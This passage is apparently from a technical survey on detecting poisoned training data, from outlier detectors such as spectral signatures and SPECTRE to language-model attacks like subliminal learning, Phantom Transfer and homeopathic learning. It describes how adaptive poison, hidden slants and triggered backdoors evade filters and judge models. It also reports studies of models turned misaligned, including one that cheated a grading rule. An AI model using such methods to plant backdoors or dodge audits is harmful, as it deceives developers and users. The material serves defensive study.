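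Another problem with training loss is that different attacks push it in opposite directions. A record with a wrong label usually has a high loss because it contradicts similar records. Records with a backdoor trigger often have an unusually low loss early in training because the trigger makes the label easy to predict. A developer who removes only the records at one extreme may therefore keep the poison at the other. Koh and colleagues also showed that poison can have a low loss under the model it has corrupted.

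### Looking inside the model

A trigger as small as one pixel is hard to detect in a picture's raw pixel values. But a backdoored model relies on that pixel to choose a label, so training amplifies the trigger's signal in the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the input. Many detectors therefore train a model on the suspect data and then examine its representations.

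*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) uses the fact that a model can give two records the same label for different reasons. A poisoned model labels a real bird "bird" because of its features, and a poisoned picture of a plane "bird" because of the trigger. For each label, the method takes the records' representations from the last hidden layer, reduces their dimensions and divides them into two groups by similarity. If the groups are clearly separate, one may be poison.

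The grouping algorithm returns two groups even when all the data is clean, as the survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes. A developer therefore also needs to measure how separate the groups are, for example with the silhouette score, which is high when records are much closer to their own group than to the other. In tests reported in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many clean sets of pictures scored higher than sets containing backdoor records. Clean data can also contain two natural groups, such as pictures of birds in flight and pictures of birds on branches.

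### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replaced the grouping with a score for each record. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train a model on all the data and take its representation R(x) of every record x.
2. For each label, compute the average representation R̄ and subtract it from every R(x). This centres the data.
3. Find the direction v in which the centred representations vary most. In mathematical terms, v is the top singular vector of the table that has one centred representation per row.
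4. Score each record by its squared distance from the average along that direction: score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²
5. Remove the records with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned records expected, and train a new model on the rest.

An invented example with two-dimensional representations shows when the procedure works. Six clean records lie at (1,1), (1,3), (2,1), (2,3), (3,1) and (3,3). The developer expects two poisoned records, so the procedure removes three.

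| | Separated poison | Poison inside the clean spread |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records | (9,2) and (11,2) | (1.5,2) and (2.5,2) |
| Average of all eight records | (4,2) | (2,2) |
| Sum of squared deviations, horizontal | 102 | 4.5 |
| Sum of squared deviations, vertical | 6 | 6 |
| Direction v | Horizontal | Vertical |
| Scores of clean records | 9, 9, 4, 4, 1, 1 | 1 each |
| Scores of poisoned records | 25 and 49 | 0 and 0 |
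| Removed | Both poisoned records and one clean one | Three clean records |

When the poison is separated from the clean records, it creates the direction of greatest variation and so receives the highest scores. In the other version, ordinary differences between clean records create that direction. The poison lies in the middle of those records and gets the lowest possible score, so filtering removes three clean records and raises the poison's share from two in eight to two in five.

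Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if

(distance between the clean and poisoned averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. When 5% of the class is poisoned, the averages must be about 11σ apart. At 1% the figure is 24σ, and at 0.1% it is 77σ. The method can succeed at shorter distances, but the formula shows that both scarcer poison and more varied honest data make the guarantee harder to obtain.

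Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures, each with a small mark, to one class of CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 pictures per class. In most runs, one round of removal left few or none of the poisoned pictures. The trigger then worked on the retrained model about as rarely as on a model trained on clean data. The worst run left 57 of 250, and the backdoor had also worked least well in that run, with a 74% success rate. A trigger that the model has learned only weakly also stands out less. When they applied the same calculation to the raw pixels, it failed to detect the poison.

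The developer has to guess the number of poisoned records and usually doesn't know which class the attacker chose. A developer who suspects that one of the ten classes contains 250 poisoned records removes 375 records from each class. This removes 3,750 records in total, including at least 7% of the clean data.

The method also did badly against less obvious poison. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test with 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned but without a visible trigger. Although the researchers specified which class to search and let the detector flag 135 pictures, it found no poison in most runs.

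### Allowing for honest variation

SPECTRE, a later detector, addresses cases where differences among clean records hide the poison. Suppose the six clean records are spread more widely, at horizontal positions 0, 4 and 8 and vertical positions 1 and 3, with two poisoned records visibly above them at (4,6). The squared deviations from the mean add up to 64 horizontally and only 30 vertically, so spectral signatures measure horizontal distance from the mean and give the poison a score of zero.

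SPECTRE first estimates how much the clean records vary in each direction, using a method that a few poisoned records can't distort much. It then rescales the records in each direction by that variation, a step called whitening. In the example, the clean variance is 10.7 horizontally and 1 vertically. After whitening, the sums are 6 horizontally and 30 vertically, so the vertical direction now dominates. The poisoned records score 9 each, and the clean ones score 4 or 0.

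*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows that the careful estimate is essential. If the developer computes the variation from all the records, including the poisoned ones, whitening makes every direction vary equally, so none stands out. The filter may then fail to lower the poisoned share at all. Even with the careful estimate, results depend on the data. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), SPECTRE detected one attack on pictures of house numbers but could not separate the poison on CIFAR-10.

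### Poison that mixes with clean records

Detectors based on representations assume that a model will represent poisoned and clean records differently. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an attacker can prevent this by choosing the training records, without controlling the training. It compared six existing attacks with two adaptive ones on CIFAR-10, using 150 poisoned pictures carrying the attacker's label, about 0.3% of the data. It also tested SCAn, another detector that looks for a second group within a class.

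| Detector | Poison removed, average of six existing attacks | Poison removed, adaptive attack with a blended pattern | Poison removed, adaptive attack with small patches | Clean records lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0–7.1% |
| SCAn | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0–4.9% |
| Spectral signatures | 77% | 13% | 10% | 4.2–4.5% |
| SPECTRE | 99% | 7% | 0% | 0.2–0.5% |

SPECTRE removed nearly all the poison from every existing attack and hardly any clean data. It was almost useless against the adaptive attacks, and the retrained models still followed the trigger 69% and 95% of the time.

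In an ordinary backdoor attack, every picture with the trigger has the attacker's label, so the model can learn the trigger as a separate shortcut. The adaptive attacks also included pictures that had the trigger but kept their correct labels. The model therefore had to combine the trigger with the picture's ordinary content, which made its representations of poisoned and clean pictures overlap. Weaker and more varied triggers during training scattered the poisoned records further.

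This disguise lowered the blended-pattern attack's success rate from 89% in its ordinary form to 76.5% in its adaptive form. When Qi and colleagues increased the poison to 1,000 records, the detectors began to find it again. Someone who already knew which records were poisoned could also still see some difference between them and the clean ones. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that poison can become undetectable.

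### Gradients in language models

A record's gradient shows how training on that record would change the model's parameters, so it measures influence more directly than the record's content does. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to filter fine-tuning data for language models. The method computes each record's gradient for the model's output layer. This gradient is a large table of numbers, and its singular values measure how strongly it points in each of several independent directions. The method takes the 16 largest singular values, divides each by their sum and computes the entropy of the resulting shares, as CuraWeb's developers did for the shares of subjects. It then scales the entropy so that 0 means the whole gradient points in one direction and 1 means it spreads equally over all 16.

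Poisoned records scored higher than clean ones in the experiments. Zhao and colleagues think this is because a clean record mostly reinforces things the model already does, while a poisoned one must also teach it to connect a trigger with an unrelated answer. They set the threshold at the low point between the two peaks in the distribution of scores, or at 0.7 if there is no clear low point.

The GradSentry tests used the language model Llama 2 and four question-and-answer datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 records each, with 10% of the records poisoned. Three attacks used inserted words or sentences as triggers, and one used a biblical writing style. GradSentry found every poisoned record in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and the backdoor never worked afterwards. On three of the datasets, it removed less than 1% of the clean records. On the fourth, WebQA, the reported figures imply that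 it removed about 9%.

On data without any poison, where a filter should ideally remove nothing, the method kept 97% of the records on average and 89% on WebQA. Two older methods that group similar records kept 73% and 79% on average.

All four attacks taught the model to end its answer with an invitation to click a malicious link. Zhao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that surrounded the trigger and the link with ordinary text. GradSentry still found every poisoned record, which they attribute to the link's strong effect on the gradient. A search for repeated phrases would probably have found these records too, so the results are little evidence that GradSentry can find poison whose answers look normal, such as a biased comparison of two printers. Zhao and colleagues did not test an attack that directly searches for records with low scores, and they name this as an open problem.

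### A difference the attacker cannot remove

If attackers can hide any difference that a detector measures, a developer could look for one that they can't hide without weakening the attack. For pictures paired with text, *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for a pattern that poisoned records share. A small number of these records must all push the model towards the same result, so they should have something in common even if each looks normal.

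TraceGuard looks for these patterns with six measurements, using a public model so that the developer doesn't have to train one first. Some measurements compare the records with the most similar pictures to those with the most similar captions. These two sets of neighbours differ if, for example, a picture resembles many pictures of dogs but its caption resembles captions about cats. Other measurements check how often a phrase recurs in the data, and whether deleting it makes a caption fit the neighbouring pictures better. TraceGuard ranks the records on several combinations of these measurements and looks for records near the top of more than one ranking. How much it removes depends on how clearly those records stand out.

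In tests with 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned records and 5.4% of the clean ones. The best competing filter removed an average of 46.9% of the poisoned records and 23.0% of the clean ones. In the worst case, TraceGuard removed 16.2% of the clean records. In 13 of the set-ups, the attack worked at most 1% of the time after TraceGuard's filtering.

A few missed records can be enough for an attack to succeed. Against one attack, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison, but the attack's success rate was 94.0%, compared with 93.1% without filtering. Removing all the poison lowered it to 1.6%.

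Li, Xiao and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method fully and adapted to it. Changing both pictures and wording cut detection to 1% in one case, but it also lowered the attack's success rate before any filtering from 87% to 8%, which supports the idea that hiding the pattern weakens the attack. In another case, using two alternative phrasings cut detection to 13%, and the success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. The trade-off therefore exists, but defenders can't rely on it. The method also needs enough poison for a pattern to emerge. It handled one attack well at higher poisoning rates but missed the poison at all four rates tested below 5%.

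### Poison that looks like ordinary work

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested detectors on poisoned records with no strange ending or false caption. They studied a company that fine-tunes a model on mathematics problems contributed by its users. The poisoned contributions were ordinary problems, along with requests for a problem on a given topic, and they made the model more likely to reveal other users' problems. With 50 such records, the share of other users' problems that an attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.8% for one model.

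The researchers mixed 100 poisoned records with 5,040 clean ones and ran three text anomaly detectors on the questions, on the answers, and on both together. Each detector flagged the most unusual 2% of records, which matched the true share of poison. In five of the nine tests, the detectors found no poisoned records. The best result, from a detector called CVDD applied to the answers, had an F1 score of 0.378. It found 39% of the poisoned records, but 63% of the records it flagged were clean. These wrongly flagged records made up roughly 1.3% of all the clean data. A language model asked to judge each record's quality and safety found only 4% of the poison.

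Nobody had designed these records to evade the detectors. Furukawa and Oprea's result shows that adding anomaly detection to a quality filter may help little when the attacker contributes the kind of data the developer asked for. It does not contradict GradSentry's result, because they tried one type of attack on one dataset and their detectors examined text rather than gradients.

### Relying on a trusted reference set

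Most of these detectors estimate what is normal from data that may itself contain poison. A trusted reference set gives the developer a separate standard, and Konstantinov and Lampert used one to compare whole sources. Many detectors that check individual records also depend on such a set, and *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when it is not completely clean.

One detector found 99.95% of the poisoned records when it had 100 clean reference pictures, but only 3.11% when the researchers replaced one of the 100 with a poisoned picture. Other defences were less fragile but also became less effective. A method for removing backdoors from trained models lowered the attack success rate to 13% with 1,000 clean reference pictures, but only to 82% when eight of them were poisoned.

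A developer whose sources are all untrusted has to choose the reference set from the suspect data. If 1% of that data is poisoned, 100 records picked at random have a 37% chance of all being clean. At 0.1% the chance is 90%. Outlier detectors might seem able to improve these odds by picking the most normal-looking records. Zeng and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, choosing 100 pictures per class. The table gives the share of the chosen pictures in the attacked class that were clean:

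| Attack | Random choice | Closest to class average | Lowest spectral score | Highest early loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 83.3% | 92% | 82.7% | 69.0% |
| Backdoor with correct labels | 90% | 90% | 94.0% | 82.0% |
| Altered pictures with correct labels | 90% | 90% | 87.0% | 92.4% |

None of the methods reached the purity that the defences need, and several did worse than chance. A variant of the first method measured each picture's distance from a typical picture reconstructed from the trained model. Against the backdoor with correct labels, all 100 pictures it chose as clean were poisoned, apparently because the poisoned pictures had come to look more typical of the class than the real ones.

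Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, divides the data in two so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. Poisoned records follow different patterns from clean ones, so they should end up in the part left out of training. In tests with 12 attack settings on four image datasets, Meta-Sift picked entirely clean reference sets under a wide range of attacks. But the method depends on poison differing from clean data in a way that raises the loss, and on most records being clean.

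### What people notice

Zeng and colleagues also hired 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies. They made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, poisoned 10% of each set with a different attack, and had three inspectors check each set for pictures that were altered or did not match their labels.

| What the attacker changed | Poison that inspectors missed |
|---|---|
| Only the label | 8.3% |
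| The picture and the label | 10.8% |
| Only the picture | More than 86% |

People were much better than the automated methods at finding wrong labels, because they can see that a picture labelled "cat" shows a truck. They don't need a reference set, and attackers can't mislead them by repeating the same error.

When the label was correct and only the pixels had changed, people did little better than guessing, and worse than most of the software. They wrongly flagged 9% of the clean pictures. In a set of 1,000 pictures, 100 of them subtly altered, they would find about 14 of the altered ones and wrongly flag about 82 clean ones. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so people might notice more in larger ones. Checking labels by hand is worthwhile for a small fine-tuning set, but it won't guarantee a clean reference set.

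### Why rare honest sources go first

Like the robust training rules that ignored participants with rare digits, outlier detectors tend to reject small honest sources first. The mathematics of spectral signatures shows why. If a group makes up a share s of the records and its average lies at distance Δ from the rest, it adds

s(1 − s)Δ²

to the variance in that direction. Tran and colleagues derive this term for poisoned records, but it is the same for any group.

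Suppose that 10,000 medical records have the same label. A large hospital network supplied 9,400 of them, a small children's hospital supplied 500, and an attacker supplied 100. The two small groups each lie 10 units from the main one, in different directions, and vary little internally. The children's hospital adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 4.75 to the variance, while the poison adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 100 = 0.99. The detector measures distance along the direction of greatest variance, which here is the direction of the children's hospital. That hospital's records score about 90, and all others, including the poison, score less than 1. A developer who expects 100 poisoned records and removes the 150 with the highest scores would remove only honest records from the children's hospital.

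A group's outlier scores depend on its size as well as its distance from the other records. If the children's hospital had supplied half of the records, the average would lie midway between the two groups, and both would score about the same. SPECTRE's whitening doesn't solve the problem, because an estimate designed to exclude a small poisoned group may also exclude a small honest one. Other measurements have similar biases, since a record from a rare source has few close neighbours, and a model trained on few similar records tends to fit it badly.

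Outlier detection can work even when the records in a class vary. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and spectral signatures still found every poisoned picture placed in it. The trigger affected the representations more than the difference between the animals did. But the two groups were equally large, so the experiment didn't test a class with a rare subgroup.

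TraceGuard's results on unpoisoned data are closer to what a developer with many sources would face. It removed 5% to 10% of the records when they all came from one source, and 20% when they came from several. Li, Xiao and colleagues warn that unequal removal rates can change the mixture of sources, and that removing a record doesn't prove its contributor meant harm.

Comparing similar data helps here, as it does for websites. If the developer ran the detector within each source, the children's hospital would no longer be an outlier. If the poison had come in through the large network, the poisoned records would cause most of the remaining variation and receive the highest scores. But if the attacker filled a separate source of their own with poison, its records would all look normal next to each other. The developer would have to compare whole sources to find it, which runs into the same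 problem as the ten clinics.

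## Poisoning that inspecting single records cannot reveal

Quality filters and outlier detectors are used to decide whether to keep or remove each record. The harm from the 120 correctly labelled spam emails that name the supplier comes from how many there are, so even a reader who understood every record and knew every relevant fact would pass them all when checking one record at a time.

An attacker can also spread a slant across many records so that each contains little of it. Suppose honest writers use "large" and "big" equally often, while an attacker's records use "large" 55% of the time. Removing every record with "large" would remove 55% of the attacker's records and 50% of the honest ones, which is hardly better than removing records at random. Counting the word over the whole set would reveal the difference, because in 10,000 records honest writers would usually use "large" between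 4,900 and 5,100 times, and the attacker would use it about 5,500 times. A model also trains on the whole set, so it can learn a slant that nobody could find in a single record.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an extreme case, which they named subliminal learning. They instructed one model, the teacher, to show a trait such as a love of owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. When they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those lists alone, it sometimes took on the trait. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect appears reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in small open models.

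A reader would find nothing suspicious in such data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used the same task with stricter checks. They kept only lists of five to ten whole numbers between 1 and 999, and rejected any list containing one of 13 numbers with strong cultural associations, such as 666 and 911. Their student models could still pick up a trait from the remaining lists.

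The main limit of subliminal learning is that the teacher and student must start from the same parameters. When researchers trained Qwen on numbers generated by GPT-4o, almost nothing carried over. One proposed explanation is that a model's parameters happen to link certain numbers to certain ideas, and only a model with the same starting parameters has the same links. An attacker would therefore need access to the model that the developer is fine-tuning, which is easy to get if the model is public.

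Researchers disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Clarke and colleagues found evidence against this when they trained all the parameters of a small model. The trait appeared in all nine runs but later disappeared in six.

### Broad effects of narrow data

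Even a reviewer who sees exactly what is wrong with a record can misjudge its effect on the model. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but its answers on other subjects changed too. For example, it asserted that AI should enslave humans and gave harmful advice in response to harmless questions.

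On a set of selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what its developers intended. The original model gave no such answers. After fine-tuning, the rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

The same code did not have this effect when the user in each record had asked for insecure code, for example to use in teaching. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model learns from the apparent intention behind an answer as well as its content. A filter that checked only the code would give both datasets the same score.

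A security scanner could find many of the flaws in these records, and a small number of such records may do little. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026), cited by Betley and colleagues, reports that at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure for misalignment to appear, and that a little further training on good examples reduced it. The paper also reports the effect in reasoning models that learned from rewards instead of example answers. Betley and colleagues caution that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

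In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a small model misaligned.

### Phantom Transfer

Subliminal learning is hard to use in an attack because few developers train on lists of random numbers and the attacker has to match the developer's model. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a version without either limit. They told a teacher model to favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom, then had it write new, very short answers to the 52,000 requests in Alpaca, a public set of instructions with answers.

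The researchers then removed every record that referred to the target, using about 100 search patterns per target and a judge model (a language model that reads and rates each record). The remaining records look like ordinary data for teaching a model to be brief. For example, the pro-UK teacher's conversion of 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit is just "59°".

Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned four students on this data: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. They asked each student 50 variants of a question such as "Name your favourite president" and counted how often it named the target. The average attack success rate was 51% when Gemma 3 was the teacher and 37% when GPT-4.1 was. The rate was under 1% after training on clean answers to the same requests.

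They tried 11 defences that work on the data, though one of them, removing 10% of the records at random, is only a comparison. This table gives success rates for six of the defences, averaged over the four students, with Gemma 3 as the teacher:

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 82% | 25% | 34% |
| Remove 10% of records at random | 63% | 82% | 36% | 42% |
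| Remove records with unusually frequent words | 66% | 80% | 23% | 37% |
| The same, measured against a clean version of the data | 61% | 81% | 36% | 34% |
| Judge model that does not know the attack | 72% | 73% | 33% | 36% |
| Judge model that knows the attack and the target | 55% | 72% | 26% | 38% |
| Paraphrase every answer | 41% | 50% | 16% | 37% |

Each combination of student, target and defence had only one training run. With random removal, which should have no effect, the success rate for Stalin was 11 points higher, so differences of that size may be due to chance. Paraphrasing had the clearest effect, but the average success rate was still 36%.

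The other five defences were tested only on GPT-4.1 Mini, where the attacks worked 46% to 76% of the time without a defence. Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and another outlier detector left success rates between 30% and 82%. The fifth defence, a classifier trained on samples of the actual poison, stopped the Stalin attack completely, but the other three attacks still worked 34% to 56% of the time.

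### What a judge model can find

Judge models are attractive as filters because they can follow plain-language instructions and explain why they flagged a record. Draganov and colleagues used GPT-5.1-mini in two ways. In the realistic version, it read a sample of up to 1,000 records, described any suspicious themes, and then checked every record for them. In the other, they gave it a full description of the attack, including the target and the kinds of hint to look for.

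Judges did well on poison they could describe. The uninformed judge found every record in a standard backdoor dataset that uses a strange word as its trigger. In another test, each record hid the answer to a quiz question in the name of a flower, so a reader without the code might have seen only harmless remarks about flowers. A GPT-5 judge that knew the code found all 1,035 of these records and wrongly flagged none of 1,035 ordinary ones.

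The fully informed judge flagged 1.4% to 5.8% of the records poisoned by Phantom Transfer, depending on the target. The uninformed judge flagged 0.1% to 1.2% of them, compared with 7.8% of clean records.

This failure is partly built into the experiment, because GPT-5.1-mini had already screened the records three times when the researchers prepared the attack. Any signs of poisoning that remained were ones it had already missed. A stronger judge might find more. Draganov and colleagues say the records look harmless to them too, but they did not formally test human reviewers.

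The test was also unusually hard for the outlier detectors. In the main experiments, the whole dataset was poisoned, so there was no clean majority for the poison to differ from, and removing 5% of such a dataset leaves the rest poisoned. The detectors also worked on general-purpose text embeddings, whereas spectral signatures was designed for the representations of a model trained on the suspect data. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well these detectors would work if only a small part of the data were poisoned in this way.

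Some of the slant may be visible in the answers. One pro-UK record, which the informed judge did remove, lists "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." as three things that people forget for a party. The paraphrase changed the British "bin liners" to "trash bags" but kept all three items. Rewording cannot remove all of the slant if part of it lies in which examples the teacher chooses.

Draganov and colleagues think models may learn similar associations between wording and ideas during pretraining, which would explain why the slant passes between unrelated models. The slant also transferred better when requests gave the teacher more freedom. Trained on 5,000 answers to very open requests, Gemma 3 named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for moderately open ones. But the cause is still unclear. When the researchers altered a teacher's internal state to make it praise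 the target openly, the resulting data usually had less effect than the filtered data.

The classifier trained on the actual poison suggests how inspecting a whole set could work better than inspecting single records. It identified which of five datasets, one clean and four poisoned, a record came from 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. That is too inaccurate for cleaning a dataset record by record. But a small advantage adds up over thousands of records, as it does for "large" and "big", so the classifier could probably recognise a whole delivery from one of these teachers. A real developer, however, would have no samples of the poison to train it on.

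### Where the slant fails to transfer

Phantom Transfer was much less effective for some targets and models. The pro-Stalin data that GPT-4.1 produced had success rates of only 0% to 2%, perhaps because the model did not adopt the role. The slant towards Reagan reached 96% in Qwen3 and 74% in Llama 3.1, but only 6% in Gemma 4.

In a wider test, Draganov and colleagues made datasets for 30 public figures and trained three sizes of Gemma 3 on each. In the largest model, the rate rose by at least 10 percentage points for 11 of the figures, including Neil Armstrong and Nelson Mandela, and by 8 points or less for the other 19. The rates for Pablo Picasso, George Orwell and three others did not change in any of the three models. The smaller models were easier to slant towards people they already favoured. An attacker trying to promote a little-known company might therefore have less success, but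 Draganov and colleagues did not test this.

The attack's success also depended on the share of poisoned records. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned records among 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 among 10,000. The simple backdoor, by contrast, needed about 250 documents regardless of the amount of clean data. A contractor who delivers most of a fine-tuning set could reach such a share, but someone who plants comments on websites could not. The experiments ended with the poisoned fine-tuning, so they do not show whether the slant would survive a developer's later training. They also do not show whether the attack would work in a pipeline that the attacker knows nothing about.

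### Audits of the trained model

Because inspecting the data revealed so little, Draganov and colleagues also examined the trained models. They asked models with the pro-Reagan slant a few direct questions, such as where their loyalty lay, and had GPT-5 judge the answers. GPT-5 flagged a problem in every test of the slanted models, but also in 30% of the tests of an unpoisoned Gemma 3. It identified the problem as a slant less often, in 0% to 60% of the tests depending on the model. Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another at length, gave similar scores to slanted and clean models.

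A backdoor was harder to find. It made models favour Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan. Even though half of the 50,000 training records were clean, neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing removed the backdoor. Direct questions never revealed what it was. They raised suspicion in 80% of the tests of Gemma 3 and in no more than 20% for the other three models, compared with 10% for the clean model.

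A developer could have caught the version without a trigger with a simpler check, by asking the model about many kinds of favourite before and after fine-tuning, because clean models almost never named Reagan as their favourite president. Scores on ordinary benchmarks might also have revealed a problem. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, after training on Gemma 3's clean short answers, but 23% to 36% after training on the poisoned ones. With GPT-4.1 as the teacher, the gap was smaller, with 70% for clean data and 56% to 63% for poisoned data. A developer would need a clean version of the data to make this comparison.

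### When clean data strengthens poison

Adding clean data weakened Phantom Transfer, and an earlier study of subliminal learning found the same. Clarke and colleagues describe cases where clean data has the opposite effect. They call this homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscientific belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Their teacher was a copy of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters and an instruction to answer only in German. It continued lists of numbers in response to prompts that contained the name Michael. The same model without the instruction continued lists for other names, or for no name, and these were the clean records. The researchers fine-tuned students on various amounts of each and then asked them ordinary questions in English:

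| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | German answers to questions with "Michael" |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 5,000, with as many training steps as in the last row | 0 | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | At most 4% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 72.0% |

The student in the last row never answered in German when the question contained a different name or no name. Neither the extra training steps nor the larger amount of data explains the result. When the researchers removed the names from all records, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

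The rate also depended on the share of poisoned lists in a training set of 30,000. It was 0% when all or none of the lists were poisoned, and it peaked at 58.7% when 30% were. A second set of runs gave 36.7% at the same point, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

Poisoned records can also produce this effect without hidden signals in numbers. In one experiment, they paired requests from "Michael" with outdated bird names from an 1838 book. The clean records paired other users' requests with names from the same book that are still in use. With 600 poisoned records alone, 8.1% of Qwen3's answers to Michael sounded like a 19th-century person's. Adding 20,000 clean records raised this to 71.9%. However, the judge model that counted these answers was lenient. When the researchers checked a sample from a different student model by hand, they agreed with the judge only 55.5% of the time.

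Another experiment used records in which a model cheats to satisfy a grading rule, under an instruction to care only about passing. Training on these records alone led to misaligned answers to 6.7% of questions under that instruction, close to the 4.3% for the untrained model, so a safety test on the poisoned records alone would have found almost nothing. When four fifths of the records were clean, the rate rose to 15.7% under the same instruction but stayed at 4.5% under an ordinary one.

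### Separating the task from the trigger

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression, a formula that predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features:

trait = w₁ × task + w₂ × trigger

Here "task" is 1 if the prompt is a request for a list of numbers, "trigger" is 1 if it contains "Michael", and "trait" is 1 if the answer comes from the German-speaking teacher. Training has to find the weights w₁ and w₂.

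| Prompt | Task | Trigger | Trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned record | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean record | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary question with "Michael" | 0 | 1 | Equal to w₂ |

In the poisoned records, the task and trigger always occur together, so the records establish only that the task's weight, w₁, and the trigger's weight, w₂, sum to 1. The trait could depend on the task, the trigger, or both. Clean records contain the task without the trigger or the trait, so w₁ must be 0 and w₂ must be 1.

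Without clean records, training favours the explanation that needs the smallest change to the model. The task affects the whole prompt and the form of the answer, while the trigger is a single name, so a small change to how the model treats the task is enough to fit the data. The model therefore learns to associate the trait with the task rather than the trigger. An ordinary question doesn't involve the task, so the student answers it in English.

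In the full version of the account, the weight on the trigger is

w₂ = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean records. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists putting weight on the task and on the trigger, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the weights for 5,000 poisoned records are:

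| Clean records | Weight on task | Weight on trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 with the same task | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 with the same task | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 100,000 with an unrelated task | 0.96 | 0.03 |

The weight of 0.76 is close to the observed 72.0%, but this isn't evidence for the account because the constants were not measured. The account's predictions about which data matters provide better support. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean lists with general instructions, the students gave no German answers. The formula also implies that no amount of clean data can make up for too little poison. Consistent with this, with 100,000 clean lists, the effect appeared with 500 poisoned records but not with 400.

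They also examined the internal states of two student models. In the student trained only on poisoned lists, the internal state had shifted slightly towards German, whether or not the question contained "Michael". In the student trained on the mixture, it had shifted about six times as far for "Michael" and hardly at all for other names.

The account does not explain some results. A small version of Gemma 3 began to learn the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones. When Qwen3 had only 500 poisoned lists, increasing the number of clean lists from 50,000 to 200,000 nearly eliminated the effect.

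The study covers a small classifier of handwritten digits and two open models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which were almost always fine-tuned with LoRA. The researchers wrote the poison and chose the clean data to go with it. They did not test pretraining or full fine-tuning of a larger model, so the results show that clean data can activate poison, but not how often this would happen in a commercial pipeline.

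### Checking the mixture

Many developers test a new dataset by training a small model on it and looking for bad behaviour. Homeopathic learning shows why passing this test does not guarantee that the dataset is safe when mixed with others. A set of customer-service conversations from one vendor could seem harmless in the test but plant a backdoor when the developer adds similar conversations from other vendors. Testing every combination is impractical, since ten sources can form 1,023 combinations even before the developer varies the proportions. The developer therefore has to test a model trained on the final mixture, and test again if the mixture changes.

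Such a test can miss a behaviour that needs a trigger. But in homeopathic learning, the trigger must be something that the poisoned prompts share and similar clean prompts lack. A developer can compare whole sources to look for such features, for example a greeting, template or customer name that appears in only one vendor's records. Adding these features to ordinary test questions would be an easy way to search for a backdoor. The added feature may not have to match the trigger exactly. In the experiment with the grading rule, a similar instruction that had not appeared in training produced misaligned answers about 10% of the time, compared with 5% for the untrained model.

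Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing features that identify a source before mixing the data, but have not tested this. The developer can still track provenance by storing each record's source in a separate file that is never given to the model.

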